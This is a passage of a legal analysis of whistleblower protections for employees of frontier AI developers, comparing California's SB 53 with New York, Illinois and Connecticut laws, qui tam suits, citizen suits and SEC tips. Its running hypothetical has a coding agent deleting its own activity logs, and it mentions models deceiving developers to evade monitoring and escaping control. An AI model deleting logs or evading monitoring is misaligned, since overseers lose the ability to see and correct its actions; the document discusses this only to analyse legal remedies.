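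In California, Judge Troy Nunley blocked most of AB 288 on 26 December 2025. He was troubled that the state board could have ignored the federal board's precedents, according to Labor Relations Update's *Halted Federal Judge Stops Enforcement of California's Recently Enacted Labor Law* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *NLRB Wins Court Order Blocking California’s New Labor Board Law* quotes him as calling the harm to people who could not assert their rights "significant" but saying he "cannot justify the risk of conflicting jurisdiction". His order is preliminary and left some parts of the law in force. MacDonald and Rosenquist, in *Federal Court (Mostly) Blocks California’s Push into Labor Law*, thought that both sides might appeal.

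Some state laws that protect workers can survive these rulings. New York and California failed because they gave a state board disputes that belonged to a federal one. *Garmon* allows more room for a state that creates a separate right. In *Sears v. San Diego County District Council of Carpenters* (1978), the Supreme Court asked whether the dispute in state court was the same one that the claimant could have taken to the labor board. A researcher who says her employer fired her for reporting a catastrophic risk to the state attorney general has a different dispute from one who says it fired her for organizing her colleagues. If a researcher did both, the company will probably argue that only the labor board can hear her case, so she would be wise to keep the two claims separate from the start.

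## State AI laws that let employees sue directly

California created a separate right to sue in SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. The law added a chapter on whistleblowers at frontier developers to the state's Labor Code. An employee whose company fires her for reporting a catastrophic risk can sue in a California court without first complaining to an agency or waiting 180 days. She must show that the law covers both her job and the danger she reported.

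### Whom SB 53 protects

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. In January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted only two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI. The list is probably longer now. Companies seldom publish their computing totals, so an employee of another lab might have to prove that her employer had passed that threshold, and could demand the figures only after suing.

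Within such a company, section 1107.1 of the Labor Code protects a "covered employee", meaning one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". There are four kinds of incident:

- theft of a model's weights, or tampering with them, that causes death, injury or property loss
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that kills or injures someone
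- a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Nobody yet knows how many people this covers. The Institute explains that a broad reading would cover anyone who works on information security, because stolen weights are a loss of property and security staff work to prevent that theft. A narrow reading would cover only the team that handles catastrophic risks. The act gives the broad reading some support because it requires courts to construe it liberally.

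The developer must either post a notice of these rights in the workplace or send one to each covered employee every year and get an acknowledgement. A signed acknowledgement is good evidence that the company considered the employee covered. That evidence would be weaker if the company followed Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), which advises employers that the notice goes to all employees.

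SB 53 protects only employees, but labs often hire contractors for red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. The Institute suggests that a contractor who works full-time for one lab on a long contract could argue that she is really an employee. California's Labor Code gives that argument some support, because it generally presumes that a person paid for her work is an employee unless the company proves, among other things, that she works outside its usual business. A company that makes models would struggle to prove that about someone who tests them. The presumption has many exceptions, though, and a tester employed by a separate evaluation firm would find it harder to use.

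### What she can report, and to whom

A covered employee can report a breach of SB 53's safety and transparency rules. She can also report a "specific and substantial danger" to the public that arises from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law.

To count as catastrophic, a risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also cause the harm in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or by evading the control of its developer or user. As the Institute points out, a cyberattack that a person directs the model to carry out falls outside the definition, however large. Hundreds of deaths spread across separate incidents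 also fall outside it. The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government.

An employee needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that her information reveals such a danger, so she doesn't have to prove that the damage would have reached $1 billion. The Institute still worries that the threshold will deter people from reporting. It probably will, because a tester can know that agents are leaving their test environment long before she can estimate what they might do outside it. Her report is more likely to be protected if it names one of the three routes to harm and explains how the damage could reach that scale.

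Under SB 53, a covered employee can report to the state attorney general, "a federal authority", a person with authority over her, or another covered employee who has authority to "investigate, discover, or correct" the problem. She doesn't have to go to the company first. The word "discover" may make SB 53 broader than the pending federal bill. A safety researcher whose job is to find faults arguably has authority to discover them, so a message from one such researcher to another might qualify. That could matter a good deal in a dispute like the one at OpenAI, where the company objects to what researchers shared on Signal.

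SB 53 doesn't define "federal authority", and the Institute doubts that the phrase covers members of Congress. The law's list of recipients omits journalists, the public and California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' own incident reports. An employee can report a breach of law to that office under an older statute, but she should report a danger that breaks no law to the attorney general, who has a whistleblower hotline. The attorney general can pass her report to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or another state agency. California's public-records law exempts the report from disclosure, but according to the Institute, nothing in SB 53 requires the officials who receive it to keep her name confidential.

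The act does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body, so a secrecy clause in a defense contract might override an employee's right to report.

### The anonymous channel inside the company

Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. The company must update the employee who reported every month on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee accuses.

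This partly addresses the problem that the two OpenAI employees faced when they e-mailed executives about weak monitoring. If they had used a channel like this one, the executives' answer would have had to go to the directors within three months, though the directors could still have agreed with it.

An employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but section 1107.1 protects her from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause for that belief, a difference she could easily miss. An employee who sincerely believes there is a danger but lacks reasonable cause can follow the company's procedure correctly and still have no claim if the company punishes her. SB 53 also doesn't stop a company from trying to identify her, and the Institute expects that companies often could, because so few people may qualify to use the channel.

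### No agency decision first

Section 1107.1 refers to "a civil action" and does not require the employee to do anything before filing one. California's *Labor Code section 244* removes most of the remaining doubt. It lets a person sue under the Labor Code without first exhausting administrative remedies, unless the section she sues under "expressly requires" it. The employee may still complain to the Labor Commissioner, the state official who handles wage and retaliation claims, but she loses nothing by going directly to court.

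Before 2014, California employees could not be sure they could sue without first going to the Labor Commissioner. The actress Nicollette Sheridan sued Touchstone, which produced *Desperate Housewives*, alleging that it had dropped her for complaining that the show's creator had hit her. In November 2013 a trial judge dismissed the suit because she had not gone to the commissioner first. The Legislature had added section 244 a month earlier, and it took effect in January 2014. The California Court of Appeal (2015) revived her case. Cotchett, Pitre & McCarthy, a law firm that represents plaintiffs, says that before the change, claims often "languished" with the commissioner without any real investigation.

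The California Court of Appeal held in *Terris v. County of Santa Barbara* that Section 244 removes only the duty to go to the Labor Commissioner before suing, and that public employees must still use their employer's internal remedies first. A private developer might try to extend this ruling by arguing that a fired evaluator should have used the company's grievance procedure. That argument looks weak because the cases behind *Terris* concern public bodies, and the channel that SB 53 requires is for safety reports, not appeals against dismissal. An arbitration clause is a more serious obstacle to getting before a judge. Section 244 also leaves in place the separate notice rules for suits under California's Private Attorneys General Act.

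Section 1107.1 sets no deadline for suing, so a court would probably apply California's general three-year limit for claims created by statute.

### Proof, injunctions and fees

SB 53 uses almost the same contributing-factor test as Sarbanes-Oxley and, unlike the pending federal bill, makes clear that the test applies in court. The developer must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished the employee anyway for "legitimate, independent reasons". The clause mistakenly refers to an activity "proscribed" (forbidden) by the section, when it must mean a protected one. California's older whistleblower law uses the same word, and courts have still managed to apply that law.

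SB 53 offers unusually strong interim relief. An employee who has started a case can ask a superior court for a temporary order, such as one restoring her to her job. She has to show only "reasonable cause" to believe that a violation has occurred, rather than the irreparable harm that a federal judge would normally require. The judge must also consider the chilling effect on other covered employees.

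Under SB 53, a developer cannot suspend an injunction by appealing it. In California, an appeal normally halts an injunction that compels someone to act, which usually includes an order to take back a fired worker. Without SB 53's rule, a company could appeal on the day it lost and keep the worker out for a year or more.

Under the order, the developer can still discipline or dismiss her for conduct unrelated to the retaliation claim. A company that accuses a researcher of mishandling confidential files would say that the mishandling is unrelated to her claim, and the judge would have to form a view of the dispute at the outset.

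A court may order the developer to pay a winning employee's attorney's fees. Section 1107.1 doesn't list damages, though the Institute assumes that the employee could recover them. The section preserves every other remedy under state law, so a careful lawyer would add California's common-law claim for dismissal in violation of public policy. Whether she could recover cancelled equity is as uncertain as under the federal bill.

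### One fault, two employees

Suppose a coding agent at a large frontier developer starts deleting its own activity logs during ordinary internal work, outside any test designed to provoke this. Two employees notice on Monday. One is an evaluator who measures whether models can escape control, and the other is a product engineer who uses the agent to build billing software. Both write to the attorney general that day, and the company fires them by Friday.

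The evaluator can sue under section 1107.1, because assessing this sort of risk is her job. She needs reasonable cause to believe that the deletions indicate a catastrophic danger. She might have reasonable cause if the agent can reach the open internet and could attack other companies' systems without being detected. She doesn't have to name a law that the company has broken.

The engineer almost certainly isn't a covered employee, so he has to rely on section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower law. It protects employees in every industry, and SB 53 expressly leaves it available to people outside the covered group. But it protects a report only if the employee has reasonable cause to believe it discloses a violation of a law or regulation, so the engineer may have no claim on the same facts that give the evaluator one.

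An employee could cite several of SB 53's own requirements. Large frontier developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. If a company promises in its framework that agents cannot alter their logs, but they can, it may be in breach. If it has publicly described its monitoring as reliable, it may have violated SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can also be a critical safety incident, which the company must report to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it.

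An engineer who reports an incident at once, before the company's 15-day deadline has passed, is not yet reporting a violation. The law would protect him if he waited until day 16 and had good reason to think the company had not reported the incident. He would do better to cite the framework straight away or give what he knows to the evaluator. At a frontier developer with revenue below $500 million, he couldn't cite a framework, because only large developers must have one.

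If he does find a violation, his trial will look much like hers. The California Supreme Court confirmed in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022) that section 1102.6 sets the burden of proof for claims under section 1102.5, according to Seyfarth Shaw's employer guide *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024). The same burden of proof applies in the evaluator's case. He can also recover attorney's fees and seek an early injunction. The civil penalty for breaking section 1102.5 is $10,000, which the Institute calls meagre compared with the $1 million maximum for breaking SB 53's other rules.

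### How the coverage narrowed

The engineer would have been better off under earlier drafts of the bill. Winshell (2025) found in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, a San Francisco Public Press investigation, that those drafts protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. In July, an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) still described protections for "employees and contractors". Between 2 and 5 September, amendments replaced dozens of lines and limited the main protection to covered employees.

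In a later analysis, the same committee wrote that the bill had become narrower "to address opposition concerns", and listed the loss of mandatory independent audits among the changes. The threshold for reportable risks, however, moved against the companies. An early draft by the California Legislature (2025) set it at more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, twice the final figure.

Several early supporters were unhappy with the result. Margaux Ewen of the Signals Network, which helps whistleblowers, told the Public Press that the narrower scope threatened transparency in a barely regulated industry. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy said an employee would need "a crystal ball" to predict the damage. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, credited the act with requiring a secure reporting channel and workplace notices but judged its protections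 inadequate overall. The critics could also cite the governor's own expert panel, which had recommended in June that the law protect contractors and third parties as well as employees.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the compromise. He argued that if too many people qualified, more of them might use the protections unfairly, and that the labs had a legitimate interest in their trade secrets. State Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, said he couldn't recall the details of the late changes, and his office declined to say who took part in them.

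The trade-secret argument does little to explain why SB 53 protects such a narrow group. The law protects reports to officials and to people inside the company, and it keeps those reports out of public records, so adding engineers and contractors to the group would have exposed few secrets to competitors. A stronger argument is that the attorney general's office may have few people who can judge a technical warning, and weak reports could make good ones harder to find. But the office could handle that by screening reports, without leaving the people who send them open to dismissal.

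The Public Press overstates one defect when it reports that, apart from predicted catastrophes, the act generally protects employees only after someone has suffered harm. The requirement of death or injury appears in the definition of a critical safety incident, which determines who counts as a covered employee. A covered employee may report a danger arising from a risk, even if no harm has happened yet, or a breach of SB 53, even if it hurt no one. Wiener told the paper that he thought the protection applied "before or after" harm, and the text supports him. He also presented protection for lawful but unsafe practices as new, which is less well supported because California's health-care whistleblower law already offered it.

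### The attorney general's first report

It is unclear whether anyone has sued under section 1107.1. Even if no one has, that would show little about how often companies retaliate, because court filings don't include claims that went to private arbitration or settled early.

The first official information should come from the attorney general, who must report to the Legislature and the governor every year from 1 January 2027. Each annual report must include "anonymized and aggregated information" about the covered employees' reports that the office has reviewed. It must leave out anything that would compromise a whistleblower's confidentiality, a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or national security.

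The statute doesn't specify which figures to include, so a bare total might satisfy it without showing what the attorney general did about the warnings. The requirement also covers only reports that covered employees made and the office has reviewed, so the total could leave out the product engineer's letter and any letter nobody had read. If only two or three people have made reports, the confidentiality rule may leave very little to publish.

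### New York, Illinois and Connecticut

Three other states have passed laws on frontier developers, and each treats employees differently. The table compares the laws an employee could use with California's.

| Law | Who can use it | What she can report | Where the case goes | Remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code 1107.1 (SB 53) | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic risks; breaches of SB 53 | State court, at once | Early injunction that continues during an appeal; attorney's fees; no list of damages |
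| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Any employee | Breaches of law only | State court, at once | Damages, injunction, $10,000 penalty, attorney's fees |
| New York Labor Law 740 | Employees, former employees and individual contractors | Any substantial and specific danger to public health or safety; breaches of law | State court, at once | Reinstatement, back pay, penalty of up to $10,000, punitive damages in the worst cases, attorney's fees |
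| Illinois Whistleblower Act, with SB 315's additions from January 2027 | Any employee | Any substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety; breaches of law | State court, at once | Reinstatement, back pay with interest, up to $10,000 in liquidated damages, $10,000 penalty, attorney's fees |
| Connecticut Public Act 26-15, section 2 | Mainly employees responsible for the risk of serious AI incidents | Catastrophic risks, except loss of control on its own | The attorney general sues | Penalty of up to $1,000, payable to the state; injunction |
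| Connecticut General Statutes 31-51m | Any employee | Breaches of law | State court, after any administrative remedies | Reinstatement, back pay, attorney's fees |

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes safety duties on frontier developers but relies on existing state law to protect their employees, as the Public Press reports. That law, section 740 of the state's Labor Law, is better for most AI workers than SB 53 because it has no job test, no 50-person threshold and no list of qualifying harms. An employee or individual contractor must reasonably believe that the company's conduct breaks a law or poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". They have two years to sue and can request a jury trial.

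The RAISE Act still helps employees because it imposes duties on developers. If a developer hides an incident that the act requires it to disclose, an employee can report a violation of law without arguing about how dangerous the incident was.

New York's Section 740 requires an employee to make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor, and to allow a reasonable time to fix the problem, before she goes to a public body. She can skip this step if, for example, the danger is imminent and serious, or if she reasonably believes that the supervisor already knows and won't act. The evaluator who wrote to the attorney general on the day she saw the deleted logs complied with SB 53, but in New York the company could argue that she had gone to a public body too soon.

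It is less clear whether employees can sue under Illinois's law. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The whistleblower section of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* follows California's almost word for word, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists stronger internal whistleblower duties among the law's distinctive features. The main addition is that covered employees can also report to the state's emergency management agency. Illinois left out California's clauses on attorney's fees, the burden of proof and injunctions, and added that nothing in the act establishes a private right of action. The act's civil penalty provisions don't mention retaliation either.

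The last pages of SB 315 amend Illinois's general Whistleblower Act to forbid retaliation against any employee who in good faith discloses a violation of the new AI law. The Whistleblower Act's remedies section, *740 ILCS 174/30*, lets an employee bring her own civil action. A developer might argue that the AI law's ban on private suits blocks this one too, but a court should reject that argument because she would be suing under a different act, and the amendment would otherwise achieve very little.

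The older act also protects an employee in any job who reports a "substantial and specific danger" to a government agency or a supervisor. The employee needs only a good-faith belief, which is an easier standard than California's reasonable cause. The new clause on AI violations, unlike most of the provisions around it, doesn't specify who must receive the report. Read literally, it protects an employee who tells a newspaper that her company has hidden an incident. No court has ruled on that reading, and a developer would argue that the Legislature can't have intended it, so relying on it would be very risky. Several of the duties whose breach she might report also start late. Illinois doesn't require large developers to have a safety framework or an outside audit until 2028.

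Connecticut offers employees the least. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) adopts California's concept of a covered employee but omits evasion of control from the list of catastrophic risks. A model's escape from its developer's control counts as a catastrophic risk only if the model might then carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime, or help with a weapon. Only the attorney general can collect the penalty, which is at most $1,000. The section has been in force since 1 October 2026 and neither grants nor rules out a private suit, although other parts of the act expressly rule one out.

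The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 5* (2026) summarizes the section as a ban on disciplining employees who report certain catastrophic risks, but the text bans any "rule, regulation, policy or contract" that allows such discipline. A developer that fired an evaluator without any written policy could argue that it had not broken the law. The summary suggests that the legislature meant to forbid the firing itself, and a court may well agree, but the evaluator would depend on the attorney general to bring the case.

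Her own route to court is Connecticut's general whistleblower law, section 31-51m, which covers reports of legal violations to a public body. The *2023 Connecticut General Statutes* allow a suit only "after exhausting all available administrative remedies", and set a ninety-day limit. In *Linda Kulmann v. Yale–New Haven Hospital*, the hospital argued in the Connecticut Superior Court that a worker should have gone to bodies including the federal OSHA before suing. The argument had some basis, because the Connecticut Supreme Court held in *Burnham v. Karl & Gelb* (2000) that the federal workplace-safety law provides an administrative remedy.

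An AI employee can argue that OSHA handles dangers to workers, so it has no remedy for someone who reported a danger to the public. A cautious lawyer would still file an OSHA complaint, which is due only 30 days after the firing. It also matters who receives the report. In *Burnham*, the worker had complained to a dental association, and the court held that the whistleblower law didn't protect her because the association was not a public body. A court would probably reach the same result for an evaluator who took her concerns to an industry safety group.

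Where an employee works normally determines which of these laws she can use. Most large developers are based in California, so many of their safety staff have to meet SB 53's job test and its catastrophic threshold. If the product engineer had worked in the same company's New York office, he could have sued over the deleted logs without identifying a law the company had broken. He would have had to tell his supervisor first and show a substantial and specific danger.

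## Lawsuits over the safety violation itself

If the evaluator who reported the deleted logs sues under SB 53 and wins, she can get her job back, but the agent may go on deleting its logs. A different part of the act sets out safety duties, such as following a published framework and reporting incidents, and only California's attorney general can sue for penalties for violating them.

New York made the same choice in the RAISE Act. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*. Violations include failing to comply with the developer's own framework. If the attorney general of either state does nothing, an employee cannot sue to enforce these duties herself. Courts seldom infer a private right of action when a legislature has named a public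 enforcer.

The evaluator might instead sue under an older law, California's Unfair Competition Law. It lets a private person seek an injunction against a business practice that another statute forbids, but only if the practice has cost that person money or property. The evaluator lost her salary because the company fired her, not because it broke its framework, so a customer who paid for a model after reading a false safety claim would be a better plaintiff. The company would still argue that only the attorney general can enforce SB 53.

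Public nuisance, which Attorney General Rob Bonta used in his suit over the Hugging Face attack, has a similar limit. In California, a private person can sue over a public nuisance only if it injures her in a way it does not injure everyone else. Hugging Face could probably meet that test, but an OpenAI employee who had only foreseen the attack could not.

Some laws outside AI let a private person sue when the government does not. The table compares three of them with the Securities and Exchange Commission's tip programme, which never lets an employee sue over the violation itself.

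| Route | What she does first | How the government can keep her out of court | What she can win | Can she use it over a dangerous model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False Claims Act | Files a sealed complaint, which the government has at least 60 days to review | It takes over the case or has it dismissed | Triple damages and penalties, of which she gets a share | Only if the company deceived the government about something that affected payment |
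| Clean Water Act citizen suit | Gives regulators and the company 60 days' notice | It sues the company and pursues the case diligently | An injunction, and penalties paid to the Treasury | No |
| California's Private Attorneys General Act | Notifies the state labor agency and the employer, then usually waits 65 days | It investigates and cites the employer | Penalties, mostly for the state, and an injunction | Only for a breach of the Labor Code |
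| SEC tip | Sends the commission information | She has no suit to bring | A share of any large penalty | Only if the company broke securities law |

### Suing on the government's behalf

The False Claims Act allows a qui tam suit, in which a private person (the relator) sues a company for cheating the federal government and keeps a share of the recovery. *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group* (Willett, 2026), a ruling by the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, describes the steps. The relator files her complaint under seal and gives it only to the government, which has 60 days to investigate and decide whether to take over the case. A judge can extend that period, and in practice it often lasts more than a year. If the government declines, the relator can continue alone and receives 25% to 30% of the proceeds, compared with 15% to 25% if the government takes the case,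 according to National Law Review's *Eleventh Circuit to Weigh the Constitutionality of the False Claims Act* (2025).

To sue, an AI-lab employee would have to allege that the company sought federal money while knowingly misrepresenting something that mattered to the decision to pay. The danger of a model would not be enough by itself. Suppose a contract requires the developer to keep a complete log of its agent's actions, and the developer bills the government knowing that the agent deletes entries. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that hiding such a breach can make a bill false, but only if the requirement was material to payment. If the agency knew about the deletions and paid anyway, that would be strong evidence that the requirement was not material.

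Current law allows a case like this. Brian Markus, a former head of cybersecurity at the rocket-engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne, alleged that the company had misled the Defense Department and NASA about how well it met their security rules. The government declined to take over the case, so Markus continued alone. In 2022 the company settled for $9 million on the second day of trial, without a finding that it was liable. Markus received $2.61 million of the settlement.

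The act also covers more kinds of agreement than the defense whistleblower law. It applies to requests for federal money "under a contract or otherwise", so the unusual form of OpenAI's agreement with the Defense Department should not matter. The larger problem is that a court would order the company to pay the government, not to repair its monitoring. The relator also can't reveal that the suit exists while it is under seal, although she can still report the underlying danger to an agency.

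Brook Jackson's case shows how much control the government keeps. In September 2020, Ventavia, which ran test sites for Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine, hired her to oversee some of them. She thought the sites were breaking the trial's rules, repeatedly told her supervisors, and recommended pausing patient enrollment. About two weeks into the job, she contacted the Food and Drug Administration. Ventavia fired her the same day for not being a "good fit" and resumed enrollment the next day.

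Jackson filed a sealed fraud suit in January 2021. The government declined to take it over, so she continued alone. After she amended her complaint, the government stepped in and asked the judge to dismiss the case. It argued that her claims lacked merit, conflicted with public-health policy and would burden federal agencies with demands for evidence. The judge agreed, and the Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal on 13 November 2026, nearly six years after she filed. The Fifth Circuit followed *United States ex rel. Polansky v. Executive Health Resources* (2023), in which the Supreme Court said that judges should grant government requests to dismiss in all but the most exceptional cases.

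Her claims may have been weak, and neither court held a trial on them. But an AI employee with a strong claim could face the same difficulty, because the government may want to keep using the product the employee is complaining about. It could ask the court to dismiss the suit because a trial would reveal how the military uses a model, or because the suit conflicts with a policy of speeding up AI development.

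Jackson's separate retaliation claim under the act also failed. The trial judge found that she had not adequately alleged that she did anything the act protects or that Ventavia knew about it. The act protects efforts to stop fraud against the government, so a complaint about safety alone may not qualify. If the evaluator's company has a federal contract that requires complete logs, she should state in writing that the company is charging the government for a safeguard it does not provide.

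California and New York have their own false claims acts, which allow similar suits over state money. An employee whose company sells to either state might therefore have a case that does not depend on the U.S. Justice Department, though state officials would have considerable control over it.

### The constitutional challenge to qui tam suits

A relator exercises some of the government's power although no one in the government chose her. Clarissa Zafirov, a family doctor, sued her employer and several Medicare insurers in 2019, alleging that they had exaggerated how ill patients were to collect more money. On 30 September 2024 Judge Kathryn Kimball Mizelle, in Florida, became the first judge to hold the act's qui tam provisions unconstitutional. She reasoned that a relator is an officer of the United States, whom the president, a department head or a court must appoint, and that Zafirov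 had appointed herself.

The Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit reversed her decision on 1 September 2026. It held that relators are not officers because they do not hold a "continuing position" established by law, according to National Law Review's *Back to Status Quo*. The Fifth, Sixth, Ninth and Tenth Circuits had already upheld the provisions (Holland & Knight, 2026). Ropes & Gray (2026) advise their clients that, for now, relators anywhere in the country can continue cases the government has declined.

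The Eleventh Circuit sent two other arguments back to Mizelle: that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, and that it requires him to see that the laws are faithfully executed. The defendants had until 16 October to ask the Eleventh Circuit for a rehearing and, if they didn't, until 30 November to petition the Supreme Court. It is unclear whether they did either. Companies have raised the same objections elsewhere, including in *Penelow v. Janssen Products*, which the parties argued on appeal in March 2026, according to Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause*.

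These remaining arguments may be more dangerous. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, a defendant can argue that a private relator should be no freer from the president's control than a commissioner. In his *Polansky* dissent, Justice Clarence Thomas had already described the qui tam provisions as in a "constitutional twilight zone", and Justice Brett Kavanaugh has shown interest in hearing the question. But Congress has authorized qui tam suits since the 1790s, and the Trump administration itself relies on them to recover money and pursue its priorities.

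The best answer to the objection is that the president does have control, because his Justice Department can end a relator's case as it ended Jackson's. But the more easily the government can stop such a suit, the safer the law is from constitutional attack and the less it helps an AI employee when the government refuses to act.

### Citizen suits and standing

Environmental citizen suits come closer to what the evaluator wants, because a judge can order the company to stop. Under the Clean Water Act, someone affected by illegal pollution must first notify the Environmental Protection Agency, the state and the polluter. She can sue 60 days later unless the government has already taken the polluter to court and is diligently prosecuting the case. An open investigation doesn't block her suit, but a weak government lawsuit might, because judges are reluctant to find that a regulator has not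 been diligent.

The violation must also be continuing when she sues. In *Gwaltney of Smithfield v. Chesapeake Bay Foundation* (1987), the Supreme Court held that the act does not allow citizen suits over violations that are wholly past. A polluter can therefore escape the suit by fixing the problem on day 59, though this still achieves the goal of someone who mainly wanted it fixed.

One environmental law, the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act, allows lawsuits even when a company has not violated a permit or rule. A private person can sue a company whose handling of waste "may present an imminent and substantial endangerment to health or the environment", normally after 90 days' notice. A judge decides whether the danger is serious enough and can order the company to do whatever is necessary to deal with it. A similarly worded AI law would cover the dangerous but lawful conduct that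 most whistleblower statutes miss.

No citizen-suit law covers the safety of AI models, although AI companies already face citizen suits over their buildings and power supply. In June 2025 the NAACP, a civil rights group, gave xAI notice that it intended to sue under the Clean Air Act over gas turbines at the company's data center in Memphis. A citizen suit over an AI model would have to allege a continuing breach of a safety duty that a legislature had let private parties enforce, and neither California nor New York has created such a right.

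A right to sue would have been useful to the two OpenAI employees who warned about poor monitoring, even if it required 60 days' notice. If they had sent the notice on 1 April 2026, they could have sued on 31 May, about six weeks before the Hugging Face attack. They would then have needed a judge to grant interim relief quickly, and the company would have learned from the notice who was complaining.

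In federal court, they would also have needed standing. Under Article III of the Constitution, a plaintiff must have, or soon face, a concrete injury of her own that the defendant caused and a court order would remedy. Congress cannot waive this requirement. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), the Endangered Species Act allowed "any person" to sue, but the Supreme Court held that conservationists lacked standing because they said only that they hoped to go back abroad one day to see threatened animals.

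A reasonable fear of harm can be enough for standing to sue if it has changed how someone lives. In *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000), people had stopped fishing and swimming in a South Carolina river because a company was discharging mercury into it. They had standing even though the trial judge had found no proven harm to the river. The closest AI equivalent might be a business that has taken its systems offline because a developer's agents keep probing them.

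An employee who fears that a future model will escape human control is in a weaker position. She faces the same danger as everyone else, and in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013) the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs could not sue over a feared injury that depended on a long chain of possible events. If the lab fires her, she has an injury of her own, but an order to repair the logging system would not remedy it.

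A relator avoids this problem. The Supreme Court held in *Vermont Agency of Natural Resources v. Stevens* (2000) that the False Claims Act transfers part of the government's claim to her, so the government's loss counts as hers. State courts are not bound by Article III, so state legislatures generally have more freedom to decide who may sue in them.

Even with standing to sue, employees would need to show that the company had broken a rule. SB 53 relies heavily on rules that companies write for themselves in their safety frameworks. Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes this approach as trusting companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, while letting government bodies check their claims. If employees could enforce the frameworks, a company that had promised complete logs would be much easier to sue successfully over gaps in them than one that had promised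 only "appropriate" logs. Companies would then have a reason to make vaguer promises when they next revised their frameworks.

### California's Private Attorneys General Act

California already lets employees enforce its Labor Code on the state's behalf. Under the Private Attorneys General Act of 2004, an employee who believes her employer has broken the code notifies the state's labor agency and the employer. If the agency does not say within 65 days that it will investigate, she can usually sue for the penalties the state could have collected. If it investigates and cites the employer, she can't sue over the same violation. A 2024 reform set the employees' share of the penalties at 35%, with the rest going to the state. It also let judges grant injunctions and generally required the person suing to have suffered the violation herself.

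The act does not cover the deleted logs, because SB 53's rules on frameworks and incident reports are in the Business and Professions Code. But the whistleblower chapter is in the Labor Code. It requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel and forbids any company policy that prevents a covered employee from making a protected disclosure.

An evaluator whose company never set up the channel could therefore argue that this violates the Labor Code and ask a judge to order the company to create it. Such an order would at least get a safety warning to the directors. No court appears to have decided whether the act applies to this chapter, and the exact waiting period for such a new provision is also uncertain.

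The penalties would be too small to persuade anyone. Where the Labor Code sets no other penalty, it is usually $100 per affected employee per pay period. A company with 50 covered employees, paid twice a month, would owe $120,000 after a year without a reporting channel, and the employees would share $42,000 of that.

### Tips to the Securities and Exchange Commission

The SEC pays people who report violations of securities law. If original information from a tipster leads to a case with more than $1 million in penalties, she receives 10% to 30% of the money the commission collects. She can stay anonymous if a lawyer submits the tip for her.

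An AI-lab employee would have to report that her company had misled investors, for example by telling them that it monitored every agent when it knew it did not. This applies to public companies and to private ones that raise money from investors. A stock market listing would make such a tip easier to write, because the company would have to publish formal statements about its risks. OpenAI was planning a listing in May 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026).

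The tipster can't force the commission to act on her information. Under *Heckler v. Chaney*, courts will normally refuse to review its decision whether to investigate. She can appeal if the commission denies her an award, but that helps only after the commission has brought a successful case. She may never learn whether it opened an investigation, because it normally keeps investigations confidential.

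In fiscal 2024 the commission received nearly 25,000 tips and awarded about $255 million to 47 people. A serious tip has better odds than those figures suggest, because two people sent more than half of the tips and awards usually relate to tips from earlier years. Even a successful tip would lead to a case about what the company told investors. The company could settle by paying a fine and correcting its statements, then continue the same tests.

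Investors can sue for securities fraud without the commission, and many AI employees own or sell shares in their companies. But the evaluator is badly placed to sue, because an investor normally has to show that a false statement misled her, and the evaluator knew the truth about the logs.

### Giving evidence in someone else's case

Employees who cannot sue may still be able to help decide a case that someone else brings. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started its competitor xAI, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, accusing them of abandoning the charitable mission to which he had given $38 million. His suit reached trial even though the attorneys general of California and Delaware had not objected to OpenAI's restructuring as a for-profit company.

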